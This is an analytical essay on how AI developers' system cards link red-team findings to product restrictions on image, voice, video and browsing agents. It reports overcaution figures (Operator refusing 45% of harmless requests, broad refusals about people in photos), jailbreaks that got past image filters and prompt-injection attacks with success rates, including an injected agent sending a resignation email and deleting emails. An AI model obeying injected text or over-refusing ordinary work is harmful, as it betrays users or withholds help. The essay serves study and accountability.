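# How system cards justify product restrictions drawn from red-team findings

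## From a red-team finding to a limit on the product

Before AI developers release a new model, they have people or programs try to make it do harm or reveal a dangerous ability. This is called red teaming. The findings often lead the developer to restrict the product, which means limiting what users can do with it. For example, a chatbot may refuse some questions, or a company may offer a new ability only to customers it has vetted.

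Developers explain these decisions mainly in system cards and launch posts. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Google and some others call it a "model card". A launch post is the public announcement of a model or product, and is usually shorter.

A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, that enforces a restriction or detects misuse. A safeguard can fail while the restriction stands. OpenAI built defences to stop DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, from producing sexually explicit pictures. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that outside testers got past those defences with "visual synonyms", words for harmless things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release and kept the rule the same.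 Residual risk is the risk that a developer says remains once its safeguards are in place.

### How testing turns into a rule

Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI's process. The company chooses testers for their knowledge of a field, gives them a version of the model, and asks them to record prompts and outputs, often with a risk rating and the reasons for it. Staff then compare the findings with existing policies. Some outputs break a policy, but when no policy covers an output, staff must decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. The company therefore decides what to restrict, using the red team's examples, and a developer can describe the testing at length without discussing that decision.

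OpenAI turned red-team findings on DALL-E 3, the 2023 successor to DALL-E 2, into a limit on the product. Open-ended testing turned up images that could spread misinformation, pictures of self-harm, and jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) that produced sexual content. OpenAI had its language model GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers'. It then used a classifier, a separate automated system that labels requests or outputs, to check the language model that passes requests to the image generator. That model had to refuse or adequately rewrite any prompt that broke the policy. Staff could repeat this test on later versions.

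A red-team finding's relevance to the product depends on which version the testers attacked. Testing a model without safeguards shows developers early on what it can do, but its behaviour can differ greatly from that of the released product. Even a late test version may lack the account monitoring and enforcement that come with a public release. A shocking answer from an early model is therefore evidence that some safeguard is needed, but it is weak evidence of how the product will behave for customers.

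### The forms a restriction takes

Six forms recur.

- A trained refusal sits in the model itself. Testers asked GPT-4 how to launder money without detection. The launched version declined, while an early version had given a harmful answer, as OpenAI showed in the system card appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).
- A classifier block stops a request or an output from outside the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes three checks: on the text request, on any picture the user uploads, and on the finished image before the user sees it.
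- A withheld feature is one that the developer leaves out or limits. At the launch of its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI restricted video uploads, along with image uploads that show a photorealistic person, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*.
- A fallback hands a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A question about growing a dangerous virus might go to an older model, which answers as well as it can.
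- Trusted access gives vetted users abilities withheld from the public. In the spring of 2022 only about 400 people could use DALL-E 2, among them OpenAI staff and hand-picked academics and artists, as reported in Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022).
- A usage-policy clause forbids a use without necessarily preventing it. OpenAI's reviewers and automated detectors looked for violations of GPT-4's policies, and repeat offenders risked a warning, a suspension or a ban.

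Developers often combine several kinds of restriction. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists both refusals by ChatGPT and classifiers that screen prompts. A trained refusal applies in every product built on the model, while a classifier can be stricter in one product than in another. This difference matters when the same text is acceptable in some products but not in others. OpenAI's example in the GPT-4 card is the sentence "I will kill you", which is unacceptable from a chatbot for children and may be quite ordinary in a story.

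### From warning label to system card

The system card descends from the model card, which was proposed for a different purpose. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. They were concerned that models make more errors for some groups than for others. Commercial face-analysis systems were already in use when researchers showed that they made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A model card would report performance separately for different groups, and for combinations such as age and skin type. It would also list the intended uses and those out of scope, an entry inspired by warning labels on food and toys. The paper's two worked examples were a detector of smiles and a detector of toxic comments.

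A developer whose product refuses a request has to justify that decision, because it has made the choice for users instead of informing them with a warning label and letting them choose.

In April 2022, OpenAI began a limited preview of DALL-E 2 and published a document on its risks and limitations. In February it had invited 23 outside researchers to red-team the system. One of their main suggestions, Vox reported, was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. It had released GPT-3, an earlier text generator, to vetted companies for commercial use while scholars were still testing it for bias. The DALL-E 2 document included images, such as those of lawyers and flight attendants, that showed the model's gender and racial bias. OpenAI had also learned that a safeguard can cause harm, because filtering sexual content out of the training data led the model to produce fewer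 images of women in general.

The GPT-4 card of March 2023 was much broader in scope. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields from chemistry to law. The card compared an early version of the model, which had few safeguards, with the version OpenAI launched. Between the two versions, OpenAI added prompts written by its red teamers to the training data, had a GPT-4 classifier grade answers against a written rubric, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

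The card shows seven prompts with the answers of both versions. The launched model declines six of them. In response to the other, which asks for an antisemitic statement that would survive moderation, it still expresses dislike of followers of Judaism. OpenAI said it had cherry-picked its examples to illustrate kinds of harm, so six out of seven is not a success rate. The card does contain rates. According to the best known, OpenAI cut the model's tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content by 82% compared with GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 was an older model, so the figure mixes the effect of the new safeguards with the effects of everything else that had changed. A comparison with early GPT-4 would have come closer to isolating the effect of the safeguards.

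In July 2023, seven US companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to voluntary commitments brokered by the White House. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the text. The companies promised to red-team their models with both internal and outside testers, and to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The reports were to include safety evaluations, important limitations, and "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Companies would publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as disclosure was responsible.

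The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a company that trailed its rivals could release a much better model than its last one and owe no report. *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a September version from the White House, instead compared each new model with the same company's most advanced existing one. Legal duties to report came later, and neither voluntary version asked a company to explain why a given test result led to a given restriction. The July commitments called for some third-party oversight, but the Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) that they didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

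The documents do not share one format. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o, for example, paired risks with mitigations in a table. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose a more standardised card. They list system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, model cards from Google, and "transparency notes" from Microsoft that serve much the same purpose. They warn that the lack of a standard structure will confuse anyone who tries to compare products.

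### Five questions for any explanation

Because the formats differ, a reader who wants to compare explanations has to bring the same questions to each of them.

1. What did testers find?
2. Why does it matter?
3. Why this restriction, and not a milder or harsher one?
4. What did it change?
5. What risk remains?

A good answer to the first question names the version tested and the method, and gives a count where one exists. Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer might disclose: which versions testers attacked and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. A good answer to the second question identifies who could be harmed and how, and often compares what the model makes possible with what people could already do without it.

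The third is the hardest because it needs a standard for how much risk is too much. Ahmad and colleagues, writing about their own company's practice, conclude that red teaming must be paired with thresholds set from outside. Without such a threshold, a developer can show that a restriction responds to a finding but not that it is appropriately strict.

To show what a restriction changed, a developer would run the same prompts before and after it and report the drawbacks as well as the gains. The main drawback is false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Early GPT-4 refused innocuous requests too, so OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden prompts into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, and checked that the model did not refuse them. Readers learn more about the remaining risk from being told which attacks still work and how often than from an admission that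 safeguards are imperfect, which is true of every product.

An outsider might check the answers in three ways. One is to rerun the test, which requires the prompts, the grading rules and access to the same version of the model. Developers have good reason to withhold some prompts, because publishing a little-known jailbreak can help people misuse the model. Models also change after release, so an attempt to repeat a result may fail for that reason alone.

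Another option is to read an independent tester's report. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, made a preliminary assessment of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI's system card reports the conclusion that it probably could not yet. A conclusion relayed by the developer is weaker evidence than a report that the tester writes and controls. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that when an assessment draws on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication.

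The last way is to rely on someone with confidential access. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditors who see non-public material, such as training processes and governance records, and publish conclusions that others can use. They define four levels of assurance, of which the lowest matches the best current practice and the top two are not yet feasible. Only the highest level would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

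### A rule about faces

During the DALL-E 2 preview, OpenAI asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, a short post of May 18, Jang (2022) based this restriction on the finding that the model had inherited biases from its training data, but gave no rate or example. She mentioned "potential harm" as the reason the biases mattered and did not say who might be harmed, though the pictures of lawyers and flight attendants suggest the harm was the spread of stereotypes.

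Jang did not explain the choice of restriction either. The rule let users make realistic faces, which a block would have prevented, but not share them. A plausible reason is that OpenAI wanted to study the images. It had also asked users to flag problematic ones, and OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* later credited those flags with informing a technique for more varied pictures of people.

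Jang wrote, "We believe this has been effective in limiting potential harm", but the figures in the post cover violations of the whole content policy and do not show how many realistic faces users shared before or after the request. Users had made over 3 million images, and OpenAI's systems or staff had flagged less than 0.05% of those downloaded or publicly shared. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, that would come to fewer than 1,500 flagged images and roughly 450 confirmed violations. Jang gave no estimate of the remaining risk and said that the practice would continue.

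OpenAI soon lifted the rule, but gave a different reason from the one it had given in May. It told testers in an email, quoted in Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*, that the system now rejected attempts to depict any public figure and blocked uploads of faces, which reduced the risk of deceptive content. Neither measure addresses bias. In September 2022 OpenAI allowed face uploads as well, citing new detection and response techniques, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022).

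Anyone with an account could have tested parts of this by uploading a photograph, or by asking for a hundred images of lawyers and counting the women. But confirming the share of images flagged would have required access to OpenAI's own records.

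## Risks paired with mitigations: voices and images of real people

One way to explain a restriction is to list the risk in a table beside the measure against it. The fullest example is OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which is now a historical document because OpenAI has made newer models the default for spoken conversations with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) describes the first voice feature in ChatGPT as a chain of three models: one turned speech into text, another wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. The second and third models received no sound. The risks arose because GPT-4o processes sound directly, in the same neural network as text and images. It can therefore pick up an accent, recognise a speaker or copy a voice, and OpenAI had to decide which of these abilities to let people use.

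### Four phases of testing

Between early March and late June 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to successive versions of the model. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages. Ten tested early versions, one question and answer at a time. Thirty tried versions with the first safeguards, and 65 then tested improved safeguards in longer conversations. In the last phase, 65 testers spoke to near-final versions in real time through the iPhone app, much as customers would. OpenAI seldom says in which phase testers found a problem, so readers usually can't tell whether the model already had safeguards at that point.

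OpenAI then turned many of the findings into scored tests. It also took existing written tests and had Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, read the questions aloud. OpenAI usually graded a transcript of the model's reply. Converting written tests was an efficient way to reuse many questions, but the resulting speech was clean and synthetic. OpenAI concedes that such tests may not capture differences in tone, background noise or people talking over each other.

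### The six rows

OpenAI's table has six rows, each with a risk and its mitigations. The version below condenses them and adds, from other parts of the card, the reasons for each restriction and any test results.

| Risk | Restriction | Grounds | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a voice without permission | Preset voices only; a classifier cuts off any other voice | Testing produced accidental imitations of users | Recall 1.0, precision 0.96 (English) |
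| Identifying a speaker by voice | Refusal, except for famous quotations | Privacy worry; the early model sometimes complied in tests | Correct refusals up from 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Reproducing copyrighted material | Refusal; filters that block music; no singing in the alpha, a limited early release | General worry | None |
| Guessing personal traits | Refusal or a hedged answer, depending on the trait | A recorded example from red teaming | Correct behaviour up from 0.60 to 0.84 |
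| Disallowed content spoken aloud | A classifier checks transcripts and blocks severe cases | General worry, carried over from text | Safe replies: 0.99 in text, 1.0 in speech |
| Erotic or violent speech | A classifier checks transcripts of requests and blocks them | Worry that speech affects people more than text | None |

The observation in the first row is the best described. In a recording that OpenAI published with the card, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's. OpenAI described such incidents as rare and linked some of them to short, often inaudible user messages, which tend to occur when someone coughs or uses the model hands-free in a noisy car.

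OpenAI's larger worry in that row was deliberate imitation, in which someone supplies a clip of another person and asks for a speech in that person's voice, to commit fraud or spread false information. The accidents make this worry more credible because they show that the model could copy a voice from a conversation, though they don't show that anyone could make it do so on request. The preset voices address both problems. OpenAI trained the model on examples that always used the assigned voice, and added a classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it and stops the output if the voice doesn't match.

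For personal traits, OpenAI published a recording of a jailbreak that worked on an early version of the model. It described no incident of speaker identification, but the early model's score of 0.83 means it failed to refuse in about one test in six. The score is evidence of the behaviour, but not of harm from it.

The other three rows are based on what the model might do. The ban on singing has some of the weakest evidence in the table, since OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o would repeat material from its training data but didn't report the result. It is also the broadest restriction, ruling out even songs that nobody owns. A plausible reason for a total ban is that it's much easier to stop a model from singing than to have it work out which songs are under copyright. OpenAI seems to have meant the ban as a stopgap, because it applied the ban only to the alpha and listed copyright again among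 the risks for which its measures were still immature.

OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because it thought that speech might be more evocative or harmful than the same words in text. The safeguard fits that reason poorly because it checks a transcript of the request, which doesn't capture sound. OpenAI says it didn't design these measures for moans, screams or gunshots, though it had some evidence that the model refuses to make sound effects anyway.

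During early testing, some users spoke to the model as though they had formed a bond with it, with remarks such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI called these instances seemingly benign and promised further study, but they led to no restriction. The table therefore does not list everything found in testing, and OpenAI calls the risks in it illustrative.

### Precision, recall and a "minimal" risk

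The classifier that enforces the preset voices has the strongest scores in the card. In English, OpenAI reports a recall of 1.0, meaning the classifier caught every test case in which the voice departed from the preset one, and a precision of 0.96, meaning about 4 in 100 of its alarms were false. In a sample of other widely spoken languages, recall was the same and precision was 0.95.

Each false alarm ends someone's conversation. OpenAI admits that it may disconnect more conversations than necessary when people aren't speaking English, and treats this as a problem of product quality. The precision figure doesn't show how many conversations are wrongly cut off, because precision depends on how common violations are in the test. If half the test samples were violations, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the innocent samples. If the model then copied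 a voice in 10 out of 10,000 real conversations, the same classifier would catch those 10 and cut off roughly 400 innocent ones, and its precision would drop to about 2%. OpenAI would hardly have released such a product, so innocent samples probably outnumbered violations in the test. But the card doesn't give the proportion of violations in the test, so readers can't work out how many conversations are wrongly cut off.

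OpenAI concludes from the classifier's performance that the residual risk of unauthorised voice generation is "minimal". A perfect score supports that conclusion more strongly when the test is larger. If a classifier misses a fraction *p* of violations, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the miss rate of about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The true miss rate could therefore be as high as about 3% after 100 samples with no misses, or about 0.3% after 1,000.

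OpenAI doesn't give the number of samples. The bound is also looser for any single language. If 1,000 samples were spread evenly over 20 languages, each language would have 50 samples and a bound of about 6%.

The calculation also assumes that the samples resemble real use. OpenAI's samples included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. The hardest case is probably a user who sounds like the chosen preset, and it isn't clear how many such voices the test contained. OpenAI counts only "meaningful" deviations and doesn't define the word.

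Even so, the conclusion is plausible for accidents, because the model has to copy a voice and the classifier then has to miss it. If the model copied a voice in one conversation in 1,000, and the classifier missed 3% of those cases, about 3 conversations in 100,000 would be affected. In most of them, the user would only hear an unsettling imitation of their own voice. The conclusion is harder to judge for deliberate attacks. Testers covered impersonation, but OpenAI didn't publish how often they tried to get a forbidden voice past the finished safeguards, or how often they succeeded.

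### Refusing too little and refusing too much

On speaker identification, OpenAI found that correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% and correct answers to legitimate requests rose from 70% to 83%, though the model still wrongly refused about one legitimate request in six. A typical legitimate request asks who said "four score and seven years ago", and the model should reply Abraham Lincoln, whoever is speaking. It should refuse to identify a celebrity reading out a random sentence. Training that only made the model more reluctant would have lowered the score on legitimate requests, so the rise in both scores is good evidence that the model had learned the distinction.

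OpenAI based its rules about personal traits on what a voice can reveal. The model should refuse to guess traits that can't be inferred from sound alone, such as a speaker's intelligence, religion, race or occupation. OpenAI calls such a guess an "ungrounded inference". A listener can plausibly hear an accent or nationality, so the model should answer questions about those, but with a hedge such as "Based on the audio". This is the closest OpenAI comes to explaining why it chose one restriction over a milder or harsher one. A blanket refusal would have been simpler but would have withheld answers that have some basis.

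The share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%, but that score combines refusals and hedged answers, so it doesn't show which errors remained. The other 16% might be guesses about people's intelligence, which is the harm OpenAI wanted to prevent, or refusals to name an accent, which would only be a nuisance.

### Noise, and two sets of figures

OpenAI lists several weaknesses for which its safeguards were still new or unfinished. The most important concerns sound quality. OpenAI had anecdotal evidence that the model's safety training worked less well when the recording was poor or had background noise or an echo, and that interrupting the model had a similar effect. Since the scored tests relied heavily on clean synthetic speech, they would tend to miss this problem, and the scores may overstate the model's safety. Noise was also one of the conditions behind the accidental voice copying.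 A separate score for calls from a moving car would have been useful.

Testers also got the model to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories aloud, and some worried that an emphatic voice would make such claims more convincing. In a study with more than 3,800 participants, AI audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans, and conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the voice a low risk for persuasion. For mitigation, it relied partly on monitoring and on its usage policies, which forbid deliberate deception.

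OpenAI ran the same safety tests in text and speech to find out whether refusals learned in text carried over to speech, but two versions of the card report different results. On OpenAI's web page, 99% of text replies and 100% of spoken replies were safe. In the PDF, which bears the same date, the figures are 95% and 93%. Speech therefore appears slightly safer than text on the web page but slightly less safe in the PDF, and the web page doesn't explain the difference.

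### GPT-Live and the missing table

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's voice feature as the default in July 2026 with GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time and passes harder questions to a stronger model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) has no table of risks and mitigations. (The company has since released GPT-Live-1.1, which has its own entry on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.)

The system card covers the red teaming in a single paragraph. Internal and external testers attacked the models without the outer safeguards in place. They began before the models had any safety training and ran two more rounds as OpenAI improved the models. They tried impersonation, speaker identification, childlike voices and distorted audio, among other things. The early findings led OpenAI to concentrate on areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. Testing also confirmed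 that the models were "policy-compliant by default" in some other areas, including voice cloning and impersonation.

This is more candid than the GPT-4o card in one respect, because OpenAI identifies findings that changed its priorities. But it does not give the number of testers, any examples or any rates. It reports that later rounds confirmed the new safeguards were robust, but gives no figures to support this.

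The card has no scores for voice cloning or speaker identification, but it does score other areas, including emotional reliance, which relates to the emotional bonds OpenAI noticed in 2024. On difficult prompts taken from real users, the share of acceptable responses on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 for the old voice mode to 0.82 for GPT-Live-1, a drop OpenAI says isn't statistically significant. OpenAI built this test around cases that the old models hadn't handled ideally, which gives any new model an advantage, so even a small drop deserves some attention. On synthetic prompts, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91.

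GPT-Live complied with the policy on voices by default, but this doesn't show that the earlier restriction was unnecessary, because GPT-4o did copy users' voices. The restriction may even be why GPT-Live complied. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to speak only in assigned voices. The card doesn't make clear whether OpenAI did the same with GPT-Live as part of ordinary training, but if it did, the "default" already includes the restriction.

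Testers might also have missed a rare fault. If a model copied a voice in one in 1,000 conversations, a team that held 100 conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

OpenAI still kept the restriction. Its launch post describes predefined voices and safeguards against imitating real people, but neither is in the card, so readers have to connect the restriction to the card's finding themselves. The finding weakens the argument that the restriction is needed to prevent accidental voice cloning, but it doesn't affect the argument about fraud, because a model that doesn't clone voices unprompted might still be made to do so.

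In September 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers with a wider choice of voices. Companies that want a custom voice have to ask its sales team whether they are eligible, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026).

### Naming the person in a photograph

OpenAI had already dealt with a similar problem for faces in GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that can interpret pictures. According to the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the model refused to identify people, to state sensitive traits such as age or race, and to answer questions such as which of two people is more dangerous. OpenAI tested identification on photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, who stood in for private individuals. OpenAI reports that it could get the model to refuse more than 98% of the time and reduce its rate of correct identifications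 to zero.

The rule against ungrounded inferences can be traced clearly to red-team findings. Red teamers found that early versions relied on stereotypes when asked to choose between options and explain the choice. When a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model focused on body weight. After human review, OpenAI added examples from the red teaming to the training data, and then measured a refusal rate of 100%. It called this a conservative approach and hoped to allow more questions about people in low-risk settings later.

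The card gives unusual detail about the people this restriction disadvantages. Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, began trying the model with nearly 200 users in March 2023, and the group had grown to 16,000 by September. These users repeatedly asked what they, their friends and strangers looked like, which sighted people can learn by looking. OpenAI said it was working on a way to describe faces to these users without naming anyone, and left open whether blind people should have special treatment.

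OpenAI described its refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect", but it did not publish how often the model wrongly refused harmless questions about pictures with people in them. One developer later complained, in a forum thread called *How to get rid of the "I'm sorry, I can't help with identifying people in images"*, that GPT-4o refused such pictures even when the request had nothing to do with identity. A single complaint is little evidence of how often this happened. A separate score for requests that the model should answer, like the one in the GPT-4o card, would have helped here.

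### Making pictures and videos of real people

OpenAI relaxed its rule on generated images of public figures as the technology improved. DALL-E 2 had rejected requests to depict them. In March 2025 the company built image generation into GPT-4o, which could produce photorealistic pictures and transform uploaded ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) acknowledges that these abilities brought new risks. Yet according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI chose not to block pictures of adult public figures. It would still try to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors, along with erotic, violent or hateful material that broke its policies. Public figures who didn't want to appear could opt out.

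Joanne Jang, who also wrote OpenAI's 2022 post about faces, explained the opt-out in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. OpenAI wanted its rules to apply equally to everyone and didn't want to decide who was important enough for special protection. This is an argument about fairness, which red-team results can't confirm or refute. A weakness of the opt-out is that the person depicted has to request it, and so has to know it exists.

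The reasoning is harder to follow in newer image cards because OpenAI describes each set of safeguards as an extension of an older one. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* refers back to version 2.0, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) refers back to version 1.5. A reader who wants to know why a rule exists may have to read several documents.

OpenAI was much stricter with video. When it launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it didn't let users generate public figures from text, and it blocked other real people unless they had consented through "cameos", a feature that let people control the use of their likeness. So a politician had to opt in to appearing in videos, whereas OpenAI's image policy only let them opt out. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) attributes the tighter policies to Sora's greater realism and its use of motion and sound. That's a reasonable justification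 for stricter rules, but it doesn't establish how much stricter they should be.

The Sora 2 system card gives scores for some of these safeguards. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts from red teaming through a version of the model that doesn't refuse, then measured the share of unsafe output its filters caught (recall). For adult nudity and sexual content, recall was 98.4% when the prompt involved a real person's likeness and 96.0% when it didn't. The filters also let through slightly more of the harmless output when a likeness was involved, 97.6% compared with 96.2%, so the better protection of real people didn't come with more false positives. But the two sets of prompts may have differed in difficulty, and OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts were in each.

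The results include no score for the central rule, that real people appear only with their consent. A realistic video of a neighbour walking out of a shop, made without their consent, would break this rule but fall outside every category in the results, because it contains nothing sexual, violent or hateful. From the start, the rule also left users free to depict celebrities who had died, and they did so in large numbers, according to *Forgiveness Before Permission* in the University of Miami law review.

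In March 2026 OpenAI let Sora users turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they declared that the people shown had consented. It applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos and watermarked any that users shared. But the new rule relied on the uploader's declaration instead of permission from the person depicted, which cameos required. OpenAI published no test results with the change, and outsiders can no longer run their own tests because it withdrew Sora the following month.

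## Measured attack rates: limits on agents that browse and use computers

The restrictions on voices and images limit what a model can produce. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by clicking, typing and visiting websites, can also send an email or spend money. To do its work, it has to read text that strangers wrote. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

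Developers train agents to ignore planted instructions, but training only makes successful attacks rarer. They also limit the product so that a successful attack does less harm. If the agent must ask before it buys something, the user can stop the purchase. If it can't open banking sites, a hijacked agent can't use them to empty an account. Limiting access to a small pilot group reduces the number of possible victims. Developers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of planted instructions that the agent obeys.

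### Operator and its 31 scenarios

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, to a small group of users in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. Operator had to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and it refused banking transactions and stock trades. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

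The best evidence for requiring user confirmation concerns the agent's ordinary mistakes. OpenAI gave the agent 100 typical tasks without safeguards and found 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Confirmations suit such errors because a user who sees the wrong address can stop the email. OpenAI estimates that they cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI describes the same measures only as "speed bumps" against attackers.

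OpenAI tested prompt injection with 31 scenarios that had each worked on some older version of the model. The attacks succeeded in 62% of scenarios with no safeguards, 47% when OpenAI added written instructions, and 23%, or about seven scenarios, against the agent's final form. Staff reviewed the failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning. A separate monitor, which watches the screen and pauses the agent, caught that one. Because these attacks had all worked before, the scores don't show how often a typical attack succeeds or how the agent would handle a new kind of attack.

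The monitor caught 76 of 77 attacks from red teaming. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or 0.34%. An agent may view dozens of screens in one task, so if the false alarms were spread evenly, a task of 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of an interruption. OpenAI also reports that after one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, it raised the share caught from 79% to 99% in a day. This shows how quickly OpenAI can update the monitor, but the 79% is probably the better guide to how well the monitor catches new attacks.

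OpenAI attributed the small release to the limits of its testing rather than to the attack rate. Testers had to avoid causing real harm, so they sometimes worked on mock websites and inboxes, and their findings might have missed the worst cases. OpenAI limited access so that it could watch real use closely. It also accepted many false positives. On its standard test, Operator wrongly refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

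In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3. OpenAI (2025) reran the 31 scenarios and reported that susceptibility had fallen from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario. It kept the confirmations, watch mode and refusals, and left the monitor unchanged.

### ChatGPT agent and the Atlas browser

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined Operator's browser with a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. It therefore had access to more data than Operator and more ways to leak it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) again pairs risks with mitigations in a table. Two of its restrictions address data theft directly. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory at launch so that an attacker couldn't extract what it held, and limited the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets.

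Data theft was also where the model scored worst. In scenarios from red teaming, it ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time, up from 89% for the o3 version of Operator. But it resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, down from 80%, and 67% of attempts in which it would first have to fetch the data, down from 75%. The new agent could also reach more data than Operator could.

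Those scores are a good reason to switch off memory, though OpenAI doesn't cite them as one. It tested the model without the outer safeguards and published no attack rate for the whole product, so readers can't tell how much the restrictions helped. It withheld details of the attacks to avoid giving attackers "a roadmap", but that doesn't explain why it also left out the number of test cases.

OpenAI gave no attack rate for the agent in Atlas, the web browser it launched in October 2025. The agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). According to a help page that Willison quotes, it also had no access to ChatGPT memories, saved passwords or autofill data. On certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites, it paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run the agent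 while logged out of their accounts.

Some of these limits hardly need an attack success rate to justify them, because an agent with no access to saved passwords can't reveal them, however often attacks succeed. The rate matters more for accounts the agent could still use. For those, OpenAI cited thousands of hours of red teaming and warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

That December, OpenAI described an automated attacker it had trained to find new prompt injections. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents a retrained model and stronger safeguards as the response to such findings, but gives no attack rate from before or after these changes. OpenAI announced no new restriction, but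 advised users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and give the agent narrow instructions. It wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas.

### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published more figures for its browser extension, which it began piloting in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The launch post, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, covers 123 test cases drawn from 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Before the safeguards were added, one malicious email led Claude to delete the user's emails without asking. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero, but Anthropic doesn't say how many cases that set contained.

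Claude had to ask before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data. Users chose which sites it could visit, and Anthropic blocked some categories, including financial services, adult content and pirated material. Anthropic ran the tests in an "autonomous mode" in which Claude skips most confirmations, so the 11.2% attack rate probably overstates the risk for people who left confirmations on and read them. Anthropic also doesn't separate the effect of blocking sites from that of its other safeguards, so the results don't show how much the blocking improved safety.

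Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such a product should be released without fully reliable protection. Anthropic compared the figure with the higher rate for its older computer-use feature, in which Claude worked from screenshots. The lower rate is progress, but it is weak evidence of whether either product was safe enough. Anthropic wanted to get the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release.

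In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan. By then it was testing with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic said its improvements had "informed our decision" to widen access, but that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. The pilot's safeguards had halved the attack success rate in August, but against the new attacker they cut it by only about a fifth for Claude Sonnet 4, from 13.8% to 10.7%.

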